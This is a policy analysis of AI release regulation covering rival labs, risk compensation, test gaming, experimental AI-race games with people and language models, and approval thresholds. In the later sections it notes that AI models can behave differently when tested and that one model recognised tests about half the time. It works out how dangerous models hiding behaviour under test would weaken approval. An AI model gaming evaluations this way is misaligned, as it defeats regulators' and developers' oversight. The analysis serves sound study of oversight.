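Kimi K3 illustrates a limit of any national release rule. Suppose a rule keeps an American model with dangerous hacking skills off the market for 12 months, but a developer outside the rule publishes an equally capable model after six. Defenders then have six months to prepare instead of 12, and after that the public has the capability in a form that no one can withdraw. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how far developers outside the rule lag behind.

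Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the measure. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In a September 2026 comparison reported by SiliconANGLE, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 44 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's capabilities index, while the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A gap in points can't be converted directly into months. Amodei's estimate that the United States is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead compares countries rather than open and closed models.

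These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. If a release rule led American companies to keep their best models in-house for longer, the gap between released models would shrink, and the country could appear to be losing its lead even if the companies' internal lead stayed the same or grew.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

The usual objection to strict American rules is that Chinese developers would not follow them and would take the lead. If those developers were also less careful, total risk could rise. Anthropic used a similar argument about rival companies when it dropped its promise to pause. The objection is stronger against limits on research than against a rule that covers only release, because American developers could keep improving their models under a release rule. They would still lose revenue that pays for future training, and foreign customers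 might turn to Chinese products.

The reply is that Chinese developers advance partly by using American work. They can study published methods, train their own models on the outputs of released American models, or steal model weights. If American progress slows, they have less to copy or steal, so they slow down too.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a leader gains 10 points of capability a year. Each year, a follower gains 4 points from its own research and also copies half of the gap between them. The gap settles at 12 points, because the follower then gains 4 points from research and 6 from copying, matching the leader's 10.

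| Leader's speed | Gap in the long run | Follower's speed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 12 points | 10 points a year |
| 7 points a year | 6 points | 7 points a year |
| 4 points a year | None | 4 points a year |
| Below 4 points a year | The follower takes the lead | At least 4 points a year |

If the leader slows to 7 points a year, its lead halves but it stays ahead, and the follower eventually slows to 7 as well. The leader loses its place only if it becomes slower than the follower would be on its own. If the follower could gain 9 points a year alone, a leader that slowed to 7 would eventually be overtaken. Both sides can therefore be right, depending on how fast the follower can move alone. That speed is hard to measure because a company that copies a rival has a strong reason to hide the copying.

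Rivals may also slow down because they feel less pressure, as they do in Gan's model when one lab holds back. But in Armstrong's model, a leader whose advantage halves also halves its safety level, unless it was far enough ahead to be fully safe. Slowing down would then require rules that keep the leader from cutting its precautions as the follower gets closer.

The reply supports some restrictions better than others. Delaying release stops rivals from training on a model's answers, but it doesn't protect the model's weights. If the developer continues at full speed in-house, someone who steals the weights a year later will get a more capable model. Slowing development leaves rivals less to steal and less to copy. The effect of a release-only rule on foreign rivals therefore depends heavily on how well developers guard their unreleased models.

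## When a rule makes developers less careful

A release rule can lose some of its effect because the developers it covers become less careful, even if it shifts no risk to other stages, firms or countries. Developers may take more risks because safeguards have made each one smaller (risk compensation). They may do only the legal minimum when they would otherwise have done more. Or they may work on passing the required test instead of reducing the danger.

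| Response | What the developer wants | What the rule changes | The rule backfires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | The most profit, net of its own expected losses from disasters | Each release becomes less dangerous | Releases multiply by more than the safeguards divide the risk |
| Stopping at the minimum | The cheapest level of safety that satisfies customers, courts and regulators | Meeting the minimum may now satisfy all of them | Careful developers relax by more than careless ones improve |
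| Working to the test | A pass at the lowest cost | A test result decides whether the product can go on sale | Test preparation takes more from real safety work than the rule adds |

### Risk compensation in numbers

Suppose a developer has 20 possible releases, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 40. Each has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the developer 1,000. The expected loss per release is 20, so the developer goes ahead with the ten releases that would earn more than that. A rule then requires safeguards that halve the risk. The expected loss falls to 10, so 15 releases are now worthwhile instead of ten.

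| Risk per release | Number of releases | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1% | 15 | 14.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 21 | 19.0% |

The five extra releases cancel about half of the rule's benefit. Total risk rises only if the number of releases more than doubles. Weaker safeguards take fewer extra releases to cancel. About 11 percent more releases would cancel a safeguard that cuts the risk per release by a tenth, but releases would have to increase roughly tenfold to cancel one that cuts it by nine-tenths.

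The number of extra releases depends on how much the danger was holding the developer back. If the developer would lose only 100 in a disaster, it makes 19 of the 20 releases with or without the safeguards, so they lead to no extra releases. If it would lose 1,600, it makes four releases without the safeguards and 12 with them, and total risk rises from 7.8 to 11.4 percent. The rule backfires for the developer that was most cautious to begin with. A developer that leaves most of the harm to bystanders is more dangerous, but it has little caution for the rule to reduce.

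Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else, such as an insurer, will bear the loss.

### When a safer technology invites riskier use

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, model two states racing to gain an advantage from a risky technology, such as a military use of AI. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of each round it may rise by one level. In every round, a state at level 2 has three options:

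- wait;
- deploy a less capable version that it understands better, which is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster;
- deploy the most capable version it can build.

A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy its single, poorly understood version. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Enmity is always below 1, so both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

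If two states at level 2 both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing and expects −*e*/2. Suppose one of them instead deploys the less capable version for a round. Let *w* be the probability that this ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and *d* the probability of disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if

*w* × *e*/2 > *d*.

In the paper's main numerical example, *w* is 50 percent and *d* is 5 percent, so the states wait only if enmity is 0.2 or less. Above that, they have to choose between the two versions. The most capable one ends the race 95 percent of the time, and safety research can lower its risk of disaster. Solving the model with these values shows how that risk affects the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

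| Risk of the most capable version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, the states can both settle for the less capable version as long as the most capable version's risk is above about 21 percent. Once research brings the risk below that, each state does better by deploying the most capable version. Reducing that version's risk from 30 to 20 percent therefore more than doubles total risk. Further research makes the race safer than it was at the start only if it brings the version's risk below about 8.3 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, the states already deploy the most capable version when its risk is 30 percent, so any reduction in its risk makes the race safer.

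These figures are for the safest equilibrium. In this example, both states deploying the most capable version is always an equilibrium, so restraint also depends on each state expecting the other to hold back.

When there is a knowledge gap, the state that is behind can also give up for now. At an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that both states deploy their most capable versions if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses its less capable version. Above 20 percent, an even safer equilibrium exists in which both wait until one of them learns more. Total risk therefore jumps when safety research lowers the risk of deploying the most capable versions below either threshold.

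Whether a close race is safer than an uneven one depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's version works. If enmity is high and the version works well, the laggard risks deploying it while barely understanding it. Catching up would make the race safer, because the laggard could deploy something equally capable at less risk. If enmity is moderate or the version works poorly, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster.

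Lower enmity never increases risk in the safest equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones, or work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states will prefer it. The model implies that a regulator would do better to restrict which version a developer may release than to only require safeguards that make the most powerful version somewhat safer.

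The players in the model are states, but the main results also hold in a variant where a disaster mostly harms whoever deployed the technology, which is closer to the situation of a company facing lawsuits. The results are still theoretical, and the sudden jumps arise partly because the players can choose from only a few versions.

### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also try to make a race safer by changing what developers pay for computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. Safety is measured as the odds against a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 10 percent risk. If a developer uses *c* times as much computing power for both purposes, its safety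 changes by a factor of

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*).

Here *α* and *β* are the percentage gains in safety and performance from 1 percent more computing power, and *θ* is the percentage loss of safety from 1 percent better performance. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer with a 10 percent risk doubles its computing power. If *θ* is 0.5, the risk falls to 8.5 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, it rises to 11.7 percent, because the added performance creates more danger than the added safety work removes.

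A tax that makes computing power more expensive has the opposite effect. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If computing power adds more to safety than the better performance it brings takes away, the tax makes the race less safe.

The effect of subsidising one developer is just as uncertain. A very large subsidy puts the developer so far ahead that it can be safe and still win, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. This assumes the developer values performance only for winning. If it also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it may keep spending the subsidy on performance. A small subsidy can increase risk, even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because the rival may cut safety to keep up. When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better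 to subsidise the one that worries less. That developer then feels less pressure to rush, and its more cautious rival cuts safety less in response.

These subsidies pay for computing power, which the developer may use however it likes. A subsidy that depended on a safety commitment might work better, but Jensen and colleagues leave this to future research. They also checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove the claims.

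### What car safety rules did to driving

The best-known claim that safety rules make people careless is about American cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the 1960s the federal government began to require features including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. The rules saved some occupants, but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove less carefully.

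Peltzman compared national trends, and other researchers soon disputed his result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted it with studies that found substantially fewer occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but its effect seemed much smaller than the protection from the safety devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no such response.

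Seat belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. If belts make drivers less careful, deaths should rise among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who get no protection from a car's seat belts.

Places with more belt use had more deaths of both kinds, which seems to confirm this, but people may wear belts more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. They found that a 10 percent increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3 percent and had no statistically significant effect on other deaths.

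The second finding is imprecise, but its 95 percent confidence interval still limits how large the compensation could be. At the upper end of that interval, a 10 percent increase in belt use would raise deaths outside cars by about 2 percent. The United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other deaths a year, so the same increase in belt use would save about 440 occupants and cause at most about 95 other deaths, canceling around a fifth of the benefit.

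Seat belts did save fewer lives than the government expected. The government estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. Riskier driving that harmed only the car's occupants could explain part of the difference, but the official estimate may also have been too high.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. Laws that let the police stop a driver for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws, which let the police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Most estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. A few did, mainly those that gave larger states more weight, so the laws may still have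 made some drivers less careful.

The effects found for other safety measures are mixed but similar in size. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* finds that people stand closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews research on cycle helmets, in which one study found no effect on speed and another found that men, but not women, rode faster. Peltzman's finding that the safety benefit was completely cancelled therefore looks unusual, and the usual effect is a partial loss of the benefit or a loss too small to detect.

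### Stopping at the legal minimum

A developer may do more for safety than the law requires because customers want safer products or because it fears being sued. An official standard can weaken both reasons. Customers may treat every approved product as equally safe, and a court may accept approval as evidence that the developer took enough care. The developer then gains less from extra safety work.

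Suppose three developers make releases that each carry a 1 percent risk, and a fourth makes releases that each carry a 5 percent risk. A new standard allows at most 3 percent. If the fourth developer cuts its risk to 3 percent and the others change nothing, the average risk falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. If the other three relax to the legal limit, the average rises to 3 percent. The rule increases the average risk if the three careful developers let their own risk rise above about 1.7 percent.

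A rule is most likely to make developers less careful when most of them already exceed the standard and outsiders can't see by how much. This differs from risk compensation because it can happen without any change in how dangerous a release is. It also differs from the case in the previous section, where a developer reduced its safety work because a specialist had to make up for the reduction. A government can limit the problem by publishing how far each developer exceeds the standard, or by keeping developers liable for harm even if they have met the standard.

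The seat belt studies do not test this response, because a driver either wears a belt or doesn't. The closest evidence from AI developers is Anthropic's separate compliance document for California, and it is weak.

### Working to pass the test

A test gives developers a reason to improve whatever it measures. Suppose a developer has ten people working on safety and hires five more because of a new test. If eight of the 15 work on passing the test in ways that do nothing for safety, only seven are left to reduce the danger, three fewer than before. The test has made the product less safe, even though its score has improved. The damage is greater if the developer or the regulator trusts the score and allows a wider release.

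European cars show how far test results can differ from reality. Regulators judged a car's carbon dioxide emissions by a laboratory test, and manufacturers could prepare the test car in ways that lowered the result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel use on the road and estimated that new cars emitted about 8 percent more than the official figure in 2001 and about 39 percent more in 2017.

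Official emissions from new cars fell by about 30 percent over the same period. If we index them to 100 in 2001 and 70 in 2017, emissions on the road fell from 108 to about 97, or only 10 percent. Two-thirds of the apparent improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests. A gap of 54 percent would have cancelled all of it. Not all of the gap was deliberate, since an unrealistic test can also become less accurate as cars and driving habits change.

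Nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were a worse case. In 2014, the same group estimated from a small sample that modern diesel cars emitted about seven times the legal limit on the road. The following year, Volkswagen admitted to installing software that detected an official test and reduced emissions during it. AI models can also behave differently when being tested.

In these examples, working to the test removed more of the expected benefit than risk compensation did. Seat belts probably kept at least four-fifths of their benefit, while only about a third of the measured improvement in European cars' carbon dioxide emissions was real. Two industries are too few to establish a typical figure, but they suggest that a regulator should worry more about whether a safety test measures the right thing than about whether real safeguards will make developers reckless.

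The averages for drivers may still understate risk compensation in AI. Millions of drivers each respond a little, whereas a few AI developers make a small number of large decisions. One decision to move from limited release to full deployment could outweigh many small safety improvements. Developers also study their risks more deliberately than drivers do, so they may respond more strongly when those risks fall, though nobody has measured how AI developers respond to safer models.

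## How people and AI agents play experimental races

Experiments with volunteers can provide some of the evidence we lack about AI developers, because researchers set the rules and see every choice. To test a deployment rule, an experiment would have to let players take risks at several stages of a race but penalise only the risk taken at release. We know of no such experiment.

The closest plan is a project described in Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*. It began in May 2023 and aims to test how paid participants in an AI race respond to sanctions, rewards and safety agreements. It is still active and lists one article, on incentives for auditors, but no experimental results. The same grant helped fund the main experiment on AI races so far, which did not test any rule.

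### A race between two volunteers

That experiment is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company competing with one other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. The rules, adapted from the evolutionary race model that Han and colleagues had developed, were as follows:

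- A Safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.
- Each round pays 1 point to both players if both choose Safe and 2 points to both if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with a probability of 20 percent, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
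- The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

The table shows the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

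| Maximum risk | Safe, rival Safe | Unsafe, rival Safe | Safe, rival Unsafe | Unsafe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the table describes a stag hunt, so matching the rival is best.

### The preregistered results

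Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Given the spread of the data, a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction is hard to rule out, but a large effect is unlikely. Players' attitudes to risk predicted almost nothing about their choices.

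The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after players had not behaved as the theory predicted. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and simple comparisons show a statistically significant difference from each of the other versions. But the three versions ran on different dates, so the researchers did not assign players to them at random. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a higher risk made players more careful.

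### What the players seemed to respond to

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation from new data.

The clearest pattern is that players followed their rivals. In the fullest regression, if a player's last choice was Safe, an Unsafe rather than Safe choice by the rival multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others, the chance would rise to only 57 percent, and the effect just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

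The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw data, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. But in the regression, the effect of position depends on what happened in the previous round. The table shows how being one step further ahead changes the chance of choosing Unsafe for a player whose chance would otherwise be 50%.

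| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 55% |

A lead makes a player noticeably more careful only when both players have just chosen Safe. That effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect of leading for all situations, players who are ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

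Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this result is only marginally significant in the fullest regression. All the factors together explain little of the variation in players' choices. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, give some independent support for the idea that competitive position matters. In those experiments, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

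### What this implies for a penalty

A higher maximum risk resembles a heavier penalty for unsafe development, since it reduces what an unsafe winner can expect to keep. If we interpret it that way, raising an already severe penalty by half had no detectable effect. This would discourage regulators who hope to deter developers with very large fines, but the details of the game may explain much of the result.

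A small amount of Unsafe play was very profitable in every version. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with a setback risk of 6.7 percent in the 60 percent version and 10 percent in the 90 percent version. The player can expect to earn 103 and 99 points respectively, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe, so the heavier penalty hardly reduces the gain from choosing Unsafe once. A fine proportional to how much testing a developer skips could similarly fail, because a developer in a close race may need only a small lead.

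The game also protects losers. At 90 percent risk, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does better by staying half a step behind, because a loser keeps about 17 points while two tied players expect only 7 each. Losing a real race does not protect a company that uses a dangerous internal model.

Other differences limit the comparison with a deployment rule. The game has no release decision and no regulator, and a setback harms only the player who suffers it. Players might respond differently to a fine for breaking a rule than to a gamble, and they might take more care if their choices could hurt a bystander. The stakes were also low, and players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, which isn't far from what random choice would produce.

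Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test it, because every version of the experiment had the same prize and number of rivals. A test would need a version with a smaller prize for winning or a larger share for the loser.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human players of the two-player race with seven language models, each of which played both companies in 30 races. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

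For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report how often each chose Unsafe at each risk level over the whole race. The table compares these rates with the human rates from the second round onwards and with the predictions of the evolutionary model's main version.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
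| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The theory predicts that players will switch suddenly from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing Safe between 60 and 90 percent risk. Neither people nor any of these five models behaved this way. The Gemini models became more careful only gradually as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 did switch abruptly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

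People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted players into four styles. Of the people, 39 percent played the most cautious style, and 50 percent started aggressively and then tended to copy their rival. GPT-5-nano played the most cautious style in 99 percent of cases. Some of this difference is to be expected, because hundreds of different people are being compared with repeated runs of one model playing against itself. But it means that a model with the same average as people, such as GPT-5.4-nano, may still be a poor substitute for them.

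It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent. When the researchers gave it the payoffs and risks of each option in advance, its rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent. The newer models may understand the game much better, but their choices alone don't establish this.

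Instructions that described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. Simulating a rule with language models could therefore produce very different results depending on the description of the companies.

The same problem could affect more elaborate simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models act as competing AI companies, their funders and a regulator. The instructions give each company a character, and one is a laboratory that wants to show that putting safety first can be commercially viable. That company might be careful even without a rule. Researchers would have to vary the descriptions to find out how much of the result came from the rule.

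### Role-playing an AI race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have developed since 2019, gives up experimental control for realism. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that four teams typically use cards and dice to play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and that a full game takes four to five hours.

The game's creators report that the companies usually end up racing and often emphasise safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. This resembles the displacement that a release rule might cause. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. A deployment rule that the leading country seemed ready to drop could presumably create similar fears.

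These games are better for discovering possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. The creators decide which actions are available and how the technology advances, and players may act out what they have read about AI races. The results also can't show what a given rule would change, because there is no matching set of games without it. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, says the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States, which would make such a comparison harder.

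### An experiment that would test a deployment rule

A direct test could use the illustrative game with two companies and a prize of 100 points, in which a player is careful, takes an internal shortcut or skips release tests. The internal shortcut would have its own chance of destroying the prize, whoever won the race. The experiment would work as follows:

1. Software pairs the players and assigns each pair at random to one of the versions below, with all versions running on the same days.
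2. Each player starts with 30 points, enough to pay one fine, and chooses one of the three options under a neutral name such as A, B or C.
3. The software draws the winner and any disaster, using the probabilities that the players saw in advance.
4. A disaster destroys the prize and also takes 100 points from a bystander, a third participant who makes no choices.
5. Everyone sees the result, and the players move on to new partners for another 19 games under the same rules.

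There would be eight versions, one for each combination of four rules and two levels of danger for the internal shortcut. The table gives the total risk that theory predicts if players care only about their own expected earnings.

| Rule | Total risk if the shortcut's danger is 20% | Total risk if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Fine of 30 for skipping release tests | 36% | 0% |
| Fine of 30 for skipping tests or taking the shortcut | 0% | 0% |
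| No fine, but a safeguard halves the danger of an untested release | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The main comparison would be between the first two rules. Theory predicts that the release fine will push both players to take the internal shortcut when the shortcut's danger is 20 percent, but not when it is 60 percent. Finding that the fine raised total risk at 20 percent and lowered it at 60 percent would be strong evidence for displacement. If the fine lowered total risk in both cases, people would be less inclined to switch than the theory assumes.

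The version with a fine for both shortcuts would show whether covering the earlier stage solves the problem. The safeguard would test risk compensation. In theory, everyone skips release tests when there is no rule, so the safeguard halves total risk. In practice, some players would probably run the tests even without a rule. If the safeguard led more of them to skip the tests, total risk would fall by less than half.

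Researchers should register total risk as the main outcome and calculate it from the players' choices, because counting actual disasters would add a lot of random variation. In the first game, the players have not yet influenced one another, so each provides an independent observation. About 300 players per version would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in internal shortcuts from 20 to 30 percent of choices. Eight versions would need 2,400 players. Paying each player the £7 maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han offered would cost £16,800, excluding fees and bystanders' pay.

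The later games would show whether players learn to use the shortcut. A follow-up could keep the same partners together throughout, since the existing experiment suggests that unsafe choices may spread between rivals. Language models could play first as a cheap check for loopholes in the rules, provided they passed a test of whether they could follow the game. Results from volunteers playing for a few pounds can't establish how strongly an AI company would respond, so repeating the experiment with people who make release decisions at technology companies would be valuable even with a small sample.

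## How to decide whether a release may go ahead

A regulator that must approve each release will sometimes approve a dangerous model (a false approval) and sometimes refuse a safe one (a false refusal). How often it makes each error depends on how many models are dangerous, how well the test distinguishes them from safe ones, and what the regulator does when the evidence is unclear.

### False approvals and false refusals

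Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, and 10 percent of them would cause serious harm if released. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models (its detection rate) and 20 percent of the safe ones (its false alarm rate). If the regulator refuses every flagged model, it refuses 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. It approves 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so 2.7 percent of approved models are dangerous. In general, with a share *p* of dangerous models, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*,

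risk among approved models = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The regulator can trade one error for the other by moving the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused | Risk among approved models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| Strict | 95% | 50% | 5 | 450 | 1.1% |

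The best pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false approval does society 10 times as much harm as a false refusal, the middle pass mark leads to the least total harm. If it does 50 times as much, the strict one is best, and the middle one is worse than refusing all 1,000 models. So a test that catches four out of five dangerous models is not always good enough to base approvals on.

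The share of submitted models that are dangerous matters as much as the test. With the middle pass mark, 9.7 percent of approved models are dangerous if 30 percent of submissions are, and 0.25 percent are if 1 percent of submissions are. In the second case, 96 percent of the refused models are safe, so developers will have good reason to complain about most refusals.

Letting developers resubmit failed models weakens the test. If the test's errors are random and a developer may try three times, 49 of the 100 dangerous models eventually pass, and the risk among approved models rises from 2.7 to 5.2 percent. A regulator can prevent this by counting earlier failures against a model unless the developer shows what it has changed.

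Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. The podcast host Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide anything. But if half of the dangerous models that would otherwise have failed behaved well because they recognised the test, the detection rate would fall to 40 percent and the risk among approved models would rise to 7.7 percent.

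These figures cover only harm after release, so they leave out any internal use of a refused model.

### Capability thresholds

With a threshold, a regulator decides by comparing a measurement with a fixed limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses three things a regulator could measure: computing power, capability and risk. Computing power is a common first filter, and some existing laws use it, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Capability is a better proxy for danger, though still imperfect, because good safeguards can make a capable model safer. Risk itself is what matters, but estimates for rare and novel disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give a wide range rather than a single figure.

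Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for these uncertainties. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on a test of hacking ability. Evaluators may underestimate a model by up to 10 points, because users later find better ways to prompt it, and the developer may improve it by up to 5 points before the next evaluation. The threshold should then be 55. The drawback is that harmless models scoring between 55 and 70 will be refused release or need extra safeguards. Better or more frequent tests would allow a smaller margin.

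A large margin in capability points may still give a regulator little time to act. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the lower half of the capability scale and three months to cover the upper half, where three quarters of the danger arises. A threshold at the halfway point would therefore leave a regulator only three months to act.

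Raman and colleagues suggest judging whether a model adds minimal or substantial risk relative to an appropriate base case. If the base case is whatever rivals have already released, it changes with each release, and ten releases that each add a "minimal" 10 percent to the risk would together multiply it by 2.6. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the base case as either the models available on a set date or a world without such models.

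Crossing a threshold need not lead to a refusal. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for automated AI research that would trigger incentives to shift resources into spreading existing capabilities or making further automation safer.

### A trial followed by a decision

Tests before release can't show everything that happens when people use a model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a procedure with a trial in between. In their model, a single developer can sell an algorithm in two periods, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm it does to people other than its users. The procedure works as follows:

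1. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm even without more information, it allows full release at once.
2. Otherwise, it allows a trial with a limited number of users.
3. The regulator uses the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm. In an example that applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers, a trial with 10,000 users is certain to be informative, and a smaller trial with n users is informative with probability √(n/10,000). The net expected loss is 100 per trial user. Informative results are worth 1 million on average, because they let the regulator approve the algorithm if it turns out to be good.

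| Trial users | Chance of useful information | Expected value of information | Expected loss during trial | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 25% | 250,000 | 62,500 | 187,500 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
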